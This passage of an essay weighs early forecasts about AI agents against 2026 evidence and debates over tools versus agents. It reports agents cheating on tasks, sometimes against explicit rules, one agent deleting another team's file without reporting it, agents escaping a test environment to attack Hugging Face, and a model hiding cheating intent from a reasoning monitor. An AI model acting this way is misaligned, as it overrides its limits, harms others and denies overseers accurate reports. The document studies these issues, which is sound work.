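However, models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan ran 20 models on ordinary tasks for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026, and recorded how often each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios covered 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The table also uses figures from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

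| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The definition is broad. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. This may reflect carelessness more than a tendency to pursue high scores, so the rates do not directly measure that tendency.

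Still, with rates ranging from 0.8% to 62.8%, it is hard to argue that training agents inevitably leads to frequent cheating. Google DeepMind's models alone range from 8% to nearly 63%. We can't tell from the scores what the more successful developers did differently, and a low rate covers only the kinds of cheating that a test can catch. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) notes that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheating, and instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that software can tell for certain when an agent has used one.

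Forbidding cheating in the prompt tests written goals more directly. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts and checked all 1,518 runs individually. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but honestly solved only 26.1%, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. A second prompt told the models to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search the internet for the answer. The third and strictest prompt listed the banned behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

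Written rules reduced the tendency to cheat by about three quarters, from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four models cheated more when instructed not to. A reduction of three quarters is little reassurance for a rule such as "Do not harm humans", which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hoped to rely on. The result also rules out the explanation that the models in the earlier findings had simply misunderstood what they were allowed to do.

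Other text in the prompt can have the opposite effect. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. After seeing a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% did. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat labelled "accepted" cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

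Christiano was optimistic partly because people can read agents' notes. In Vaid's experiments, other agents could read the notes too, and cheating spread through them. The results also make it difficult to attribute the behaviour to the prompt or the weights alone, because training had left the models ready to cheat, but what they had just read largely determined whether they did.

The most serious case so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). According to InternetUA, the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

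Christiano's forecast about reward hacking was therefore wrong. METR was already finding frequent cheating in 2025, when the best agents could manage tasks of an hour or two, and the attack on Hugging Face came before any model had met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. But his reasoning explains the error fairly well. He expected agents to avoid reward hacking because nobody would train them toward measurable outcomes, but companies did. Nobody knows whether agents improved only through better scaffolds would have become as useful without cheating, because no major company continued to rely on scaffolds alone.

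### Reasoning that leaves things out

Habryka also predicted that as models grew more capable, their written reasoning would reflect less of what led to their answers, because they would do more of that thinking internally.

In a later continuation of the debate, one participant said this forecast had largely proved wrong, because models were still poor at combining several facts without writing out the steps, and making them larger had not helped much. Habryka replied that a model answers most questions correctly with no visible reasoning and needs to write out its steps only for the hardest problems. Both observations can be true, but the participant's matters more for safety because people most want to check the reasoning on the hardest problems.

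Better evidence had come from OpenAI in March 2025. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used a second model to read the written reasoning of a model in training and flag plans to cheat on coding tasks. They then tried penalising the model for flagged reasoning. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about its intention to do so. The researchers therefore advised developers not to put strong optimisation pressure on written reasoning.

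This supports a narrower forecast than Habryka's. The reasoning became less faithful because the researchers penalised what the model wrote, not because the model no longer needed to write it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, however, had worried too little about unfaithful reasoning. They knew of a 2023 study in which models gave reasons that left out the real influence on their answers, but discounted it partly because they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found similar omissions in newer models, which often used a hint in the question without mentioning it.

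Written reasoning is still useful, though. The AI Security Institute's monitor relied partly on it to find cheating, as did the monitor in the OpenAI study. The read access Cotton-Barratt described exists in 2026, but it depends on companies choosing not to train it away.

### Values that companies train in deliberately

Kokotajlo's forecast has held up well, especially the part about deliberate training. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. In October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, including honesty, care and minimising harm. The company reasoned that more capable models need judgment for situations that instructions do not cover. It is exploring ways to train models to understand why the principles matter, which goes well beyond listing rules in a prompt.

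Accidental goals are harder to establish. A readiness to cheat across many unrelated tasks, sometimes against explicit instructions, comes closer to a goal of the model's own than anything in the drift experiments. InternetUA also mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. This evidence weakens the model claim but does not refute it. Models mostly cheat to score well on their current task, and the tests by Gray Swan, Kouremetis and Vaid give no evidence that models carry a purpose from one fresh task to the next.

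The foundation of OpenAI's five values is faithfulness to human intent, and the spec treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people want. Much of what the company tries to train into its models is therefore a disposition to take goals from the prompt. Herd had come to a similar view by the end of 2024. Looking back on his predictions, he decided that these agents' biggest advantage was that companies train the underlying models to follow instructions as their users mean them.

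As the optimists predicted, agents still get their assignments in plain language. In Menon and colleagues' experiments, the GPT and Gemini models followed a rewritten goal immediately. A user in 2026 can change what an agent is working on about as easily as the user of Finance-GPT could, and can usually read its plan. But the safety that optimists credited to the written goal comes largely from training. Training makes a model interpret instructions sensibly, and values learned in training led ChaosGPT's helper to refuse when the prompt asked it to research weapons.

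Habryka and Kokotajlo were right about where the important influences on an agent's behavior would end up, and reading the goal file is a poor way to find them. For example, the agent that deleted another team's file would have had a harmless written goal about freeing up space.

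## Whether people turn services into agents

Even if a language model has no goals of its own, anyone with access to it can write a loop that gives it a goal. Many pessimists in 2023 therefore did not much care whether Auto-GPT worked. They argued that agents are useful and easy to attempt, so somebody will always build them, and models that start out as services will not all remain services. Auto-GPT's failures barely affect this argument, because it depends on people wanting agents.

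### The argument from demand

In April 2023, Mowshowitz described two plans for living with advanced AI. Plan A was to have AIs that are not agents. He agreed that GPT-4 had no goals in its basic form, and he saw the appeal of a much more capable successor that gave its best answer when someone asked how to build safe fusion power plants. But Plan A works only if people refrain from wrapping code around the model to make it an agent, and he wrote that people had already shown they would not.

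Turning a language model into an agent took very little effort. According to Mowshowitz, Nakajima had GPT-4 write the code for BabyAGI. People had also wanted to do this before 2023. In a later online debate, one participant recalled that in 2020, within weeks of getting access to an OpenAI model, someone had connected it to a command line and tried to make it autonomous.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, had explained years earlier why people would turn tools into agents. The essay answered a 2011 proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky wrote that a tool such as Google Maps works out the best route and shows it to a person, whereas an agent works out the best action and takes it. Since programmers can usually separate working out an action from taking it, Karnofsky thought advanced AI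 could remain a tool and be far safer.

Gwern replied that people want to arrive, not just to get directions. His economic argument is that a faster machine still has to wait for a person to approve its decisions. If people account for a share h of the time a job takes, even an infinitely fast machine can make the whole job at most 1/h times as fast. In his example, a human overseer causes half the delay in an automated trading system. Better software could then never make the system more than twice as fast as it is now, so it could not compete with a system that has no overseer.

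The pressure to remove the person who checks a program's work grows as the program improves. Suppose a program takes nine hours to write a report and a person takes one hour to check it. Dropping the check would save a tenth of the time, and few managers would think that worth the risk. If a newer program writes the report in six minutes, the same check takes up 91% of the total time, and dropping it would let the team produce reports eleven times as fast.

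People who work with programs may also stop contributing anything. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which humans and chess programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, decided more and more games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing opening moves. Chess is a favourable example for Gwern because the rules are fixed and everyone agrees on what winning means.

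He concedes that laws, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents. He also expects people to prefer agents only if they are not "considerably worse". That exception applies to 2023, when GPT-4 with plugins chosen by a person answered three times as many of GAIA's questions correctly as Auto-GPT did. The preference for bounded tools that year is therefore not evidence against his view.

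Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, not just more useful. Part of his argument is a short proof that the best agent can always do at least as well as the best tool, because an agent that only gives answers is a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting does not help. Auto-GPT's Weather-Master had not learned this, and it sent a subtraction for code review when it could have written down the answer.

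He also expected agents to learn better, because a system that can act can choose which data to study, how long to compute and when to consult outside sources. One critic answered that most of a model's intelligence would come from predicting a fixed body of text, and that agency would add comparatively little. So far, the evidence partly supports both. GPT-4's ability to pass exams came almost entirely from text prediction, but agents became reliable on long tasks only after companies trained models with rewards for completing them.

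The pessimists still argue from demand. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are trying to make their models agentic because "it makes business sense" and users want it. The page also claims that AIs tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective, whether or not their engineers want docile tools. Mowshowitz's argument does not depend on that claim.

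### Drexler's answer

Drexler also expected people to build general agents, but he disagrees about what they would gain from doing so.

In his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler considers two arguments that general agents are unavoidable. The first is that AI that improves AI will turn into such an agent almost by itself. The second is that general agents would be so valuable that nobody could resist building them. Drexler answers the first by pointing out that research and development already improves AI through many separate activities, and that automating each of them speeds up progress without creating a single self-improving agent.

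His answer to the second reason is that a system would have to be very good at developing AI before it could improve itself into a powerful general agent. Its owners could use that ability directly to produce whatever translator, designer or driver they needed. They would then have "no compelling, practical motivation" to build a self-modifying agent, which would be harder and riskier. In his view, military and economic competition would not change this, because competitors also want results, and they judge a system by the quality of its work and the time, money and human effort it takes.

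Owners of services can also test each part separately and set independent systems to check one another, which they can't do with a single agent. In 2023 Drexler outlined a kind of open agency in which people choose among rival models' plans. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* defends this approach by comparing it to the space programme, a human institution that sent spacecraft to the Moon although no single person understood everything. Drexler concludes that neither large nor small projects need "free-running agents pursuing open-ended objectives".

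Gwern and Drexler are partly discussing different things. Gwern's argument is aimed at tools that only give advice, whereas a service in Drexler's sense may act, as a self-driving car does, provided its task is bounded. An automated trading system with a fixed budget and market would be a service by Drexler's standard, even with no human in the loop. Gwern's examples of people being pushed out of the loop are therefore mostly compatible with Drexler's scheme.

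They do disagree about how much it slows the work to leave the choices between tasks to people. Drexler assumes that a person can choose among plans without much delay. He argues that basic research, for instance, need not wait for human approval because its results do not directly affect the world. Gwern expects those choices to become the slowest part of the process and expects competitors to automate them. Mowshowitz would add that only some people need to automate them for agents to result. Drexler's argument is about whether there is a good reason to build general agents, but people can build them for bad reasons.

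Owen Cotton-Barratt warmly recommends Drexler's writing but lists questions that Drexler says little about, including when people would want agents anyway. This gap is serious because a recommendation to build agencies of bounded roles has to compete with what customers prefer.

### The agent overhang

If agents are coming regardless, it may be better for them to come early. Mowshowitz's Plan B was to turn the weak models of 2023 into agents as soon as possible, to avoid what he called an agent overhang, meaning unused potential that builds up and may be released suddenly. If models improved for years while scaffolds stayed crude, the first good scaffold could turn a very capable model into a very capable agent almost overnight. If people built agents at every stage, they would meet gradually stronger ones and get what he called "fire alarms" and chances to correct their mistakes.

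Paul Christiano made a similar argument that summer. Companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models. If they invested only millions in agents, and agents turned out to matter, a small extra investment could later produce a large jump. Working on agents earlier would use up easy improvements that somebody would otherwise make later in a rush. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by about half a day, and he was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 of a day.

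Christiano thought getting back half a day later could be worth a whole day now, because later days were more valuable. Researchers would have powerful systems to study, and governments would be paying attention. If each day gained now returns r days later, and a later day is worth v times as much as a day now, the net benefit is r × v − 1.

| Days returned later | Net benefit if a later day is worth 2 | Net benefit if it is worth 4 |
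|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Christiano guessed that a later day would be about twice as useful for technical safety research, and often much more. He thought the value of a day for policy had already more than doubled in a few years and would double several more times. With his central guess of half a day, the trade breaks even if a later day is worth twice as much and is attractive if it is worth more, but the answer depends almost entirely on these two numbers, and nobody can measure either.

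One objection is that better agents attract money to AI in general, which also speeds up the dangerous work. Christiano conceded this and was therefore ambivalent about whether improving agents was good overall. He strongly discouraged people from trying to make AI safer by improving agents, partly because others would make the same improvements anyway.

*llms as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further. It describes language models as harmless planners that would give an agent a head start once somebody built one. It tentatively suggests speeding up research on agents and slowing down the planners, so that influential agents arrive before there is too much ready-made planning ability for them to use. This would hold back tools that the post itself calls useful and largely harmless, for a benefit that depends on a forecast.

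There was some overhang in 2023, since better scaffolds scored several times as high as Auto-GPT with the same GPT-4. But better prompts alone could not have drawn out all of that unused ability, because the models also lacked training on long tasks. The time horizons METR measured then rose from minutes to hours over three years, very fast but without one enormous jump. This looks like the gradual sequence Mowshowitz hoped for, though Auto-GPT may have had little to do with it. The sequence also included at least one obvious warning, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

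### What people built and used

Coding was the first work that people handed to agents on a large scale. OpenAI launched its coding tool Codex in May 2025. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that by October 2026 AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code. Hobbyist programmers also used agents for more than coding. In early 2026, they were running open-source personal agents such as OpenClaw on their own computers, much as they had run Auto-GPT three years before.

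Large companies then offered personal agents to the general public. Meta released Muse in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026. Muse browses the web, sends emails and books travel, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". On 21 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that more than 10 million people had set up Muse agents. Osmonbekov (2026) adds in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200, and first-week spending was so high that Meta had to get the payment company Stripe to raise its credit limits.

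Zuckerberg had reasons to choose flattering figures. Internal data from the weeks after the launch are more modest, according to The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. Just over 3 million people a week gave Muse at least one prompt, and just over 4 million used it in some way. The other million or so may have only looked at something Muse had done or suggested, but the figures don't show what they did.

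OpenAI announced its rival agents, called Dots, later in September, at first for subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December it opened them to the $20 tier (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). OpenAI said that day that ChatGPT as a whole had 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers (Sina, *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿！OpenAI扩大Dots开放范围*, 2026). Many of those subscribers can now use Dots, but these figures don't measure how many do.

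These products are a better test of the demand claim than Auto-GPT's GitHub stars. People who set up Muse already had search engines, shopping sites and ordinary chatbots, and millions of them came back to the agent week after week. Drexler had expected curiosity and bragging rights to produce agents. Those motives might explain why someone tries Muse once, but they don't explain why people keep using it or let it spend $200.

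Evidence that people will pay for an agent is weaker. Muse is free for most users, and Dots come with a subscription that includes everything else in ChatGPT. Both are expensive to run, and for now the companies are subsidizing at least part of the demand. OpenAI's head of consumer business called Dots "compute-heavy" a month before the wider release, and the company says more efficient models made that release possible. Zuckerberg expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient and is building capacity for over a billion people, according to *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026).

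Companies have their own reasons to turn services into agents. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps to make a sale, and Zuckerberg expects Muse eventually to bring in more money per user than Facebook and Meta's other apps do. Drexler asked what an agent would offer its users, but the company selling it may find an agent compelling because it stands between customers and shops. Meta's business model favours an agent, although AutoGPT's need for a business model in 2024 had favoured workflows.

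Meta also wants to remove more of the steps people still take. It is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard that would let a customer's agent deal directly with a shop's agent, so neither has to use a website built for people. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects uneven adoption because some businesses are wary of giving up their relationship with customers. Gwern had predicted that there would be pressure to remove people from such steps and that some would resist it.

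### How much people still decide

Much of this use, however, is bounded. OpenAI tests its agents with LifeVal, whose tasks include booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. Each of these tasks has a clear end, such as the delivery of the groceries, and most would have fitted into Drexler's 2019 list of services.

People also keep control of some important steps. Dots can reach only the accounts that a user connects. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, describes a feature called Wallet that completes purchases inside ChatGPT with the user's approval. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents*, describes agents that work "without any supervision or assistance". Both descriptions can be accurate, because an agent can compare prices for an hour by itself and still need the user's approval to buy.

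Approval makes more sense for some steps than for others, which is easy to miss in Gwern's argument about speed. If an agent made nonrefundable $200 purchases and got one in fifty wrong, a check that caught every mistake would save an average of $4 per purchase and might take ten seconds. Approving every web search, as Auto-GPT required by default, would take far more attention and prevent much less harm. Companies therefore have an incentive to stop requiring approval for searches long before they stop requiring it for purchases.

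But an approval button does not guarantee that the user makes a decision. Gwern warned that people check a tool less as they trust it more, and he compared them to drivers who follow a navigation app wherever it leads. Users who approve everything that Muse or a Dot proposes are only nominally in the loop.

People are still more involved in software development than the share of code written by AI might suggest. According to Decrypt, about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute in October 2026. That fits Drexler's picture of people choosing among bounded pieces of work. But a change that took one sentence of guidance counts the same in this figure as one that took a day of rewriting. And about one change in eight needed no such help, even though the company has good reason to be careful with its own code.

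Agents can already run unattended for more than a day, as a team of them did to produce Anthropic's second proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The team divided its labour much as Drexler's agencies do, but a model led it, whereas Drexler had people choose between plans. The project was still bounded by a fixed list of statements to prove.

Dots have a similar structure on a smaller scale. In November, OpenAI introduced a system that sends different tasks to different models, many of them cheaper than its best one. The user deals with a single assistant and may never know which model did what. Drexler foresaw this fairly well in July 2023, when he predicted that the services people deal with directly would become "functional equivalents of aligned, general agents" while coordinating other models behind the scenes. He expected that structure to make the services easier to monitor and correct, whereas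 OpenAI gives cost as its reason for using it.

Mowshowitz's forecasts also look broadly right. He expected the first useful agents to be bounded, chatbots to start agents on request, and economic pressure to give those agents more authority over time. His timing was too early, since he guessed that economically important effects might begin in about a year, and personal agents took more than three years to reach the mass market.

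### General agents, services or both

Whether Muse and Dots refute the demand claim depends on what counts as a general agent. The definitions in this dispute are far apart:

| What a general agent does | Whether Muse and Dots qualify |
|---|---|
| Modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals | No sign of it |
| Performs tasks at least as well as people and replicates itself | No |
| Takes a broad goal and chooses its own steps, adjusting to obstacles | Yes, for everyday errands |
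| Starts useful work without a request | To some extent |

Drexler's 2019 argument was about self-modifying agents, and nothing that Meta or OpenAI sells contradicts it. The standard that requires replication comes from RAND, a research organisation that has compared the economics of a world with only assistive AI tools and a world with agents that meet this standard. By either standard, the products of 2026 are services and don't contradict the claim about demand, but mainly because so few systems ever could.

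The fairer comparison is between an agent that chooses its own steps and bounded services that a person coordinates. By that standard, Muse and Dots are general agents with limits, and the demand claim is weaker than it was, because people have both options and millions regularly choose the agent. The claim is not fully refuted, since nobody has shown that customers would pay the full cost, and most of their requests are for small tasks.

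Drexler could reply that the services he described in 2019 were meant to include one that coordinates the others and provides a "seamless interface" to them. A Dot fits that description. But if the services view includes Dots, it becomes advice about how to build general assistants, with separate parts, limited authority and human choices in the right places. It is no longer a reason to expect that people will avoid building them.

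Ongoing, unprompted help is the feature OpenAI advertises most and the hardest to fit into a bounded role. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises assistants that take on "ongoing responsibilities" and find ways to help "before you ask". One example is an agent that helps a user start a business and then keeps looking for customers as the business grows. That job has no natural end and is close to what Richards asked of Auto-GPT in his first demonstration.

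In another of OpenAI's examples, a Dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It looks up the shop's price-match policy without being told to, but waits for the user's approval before asking the shop to refund the difference.
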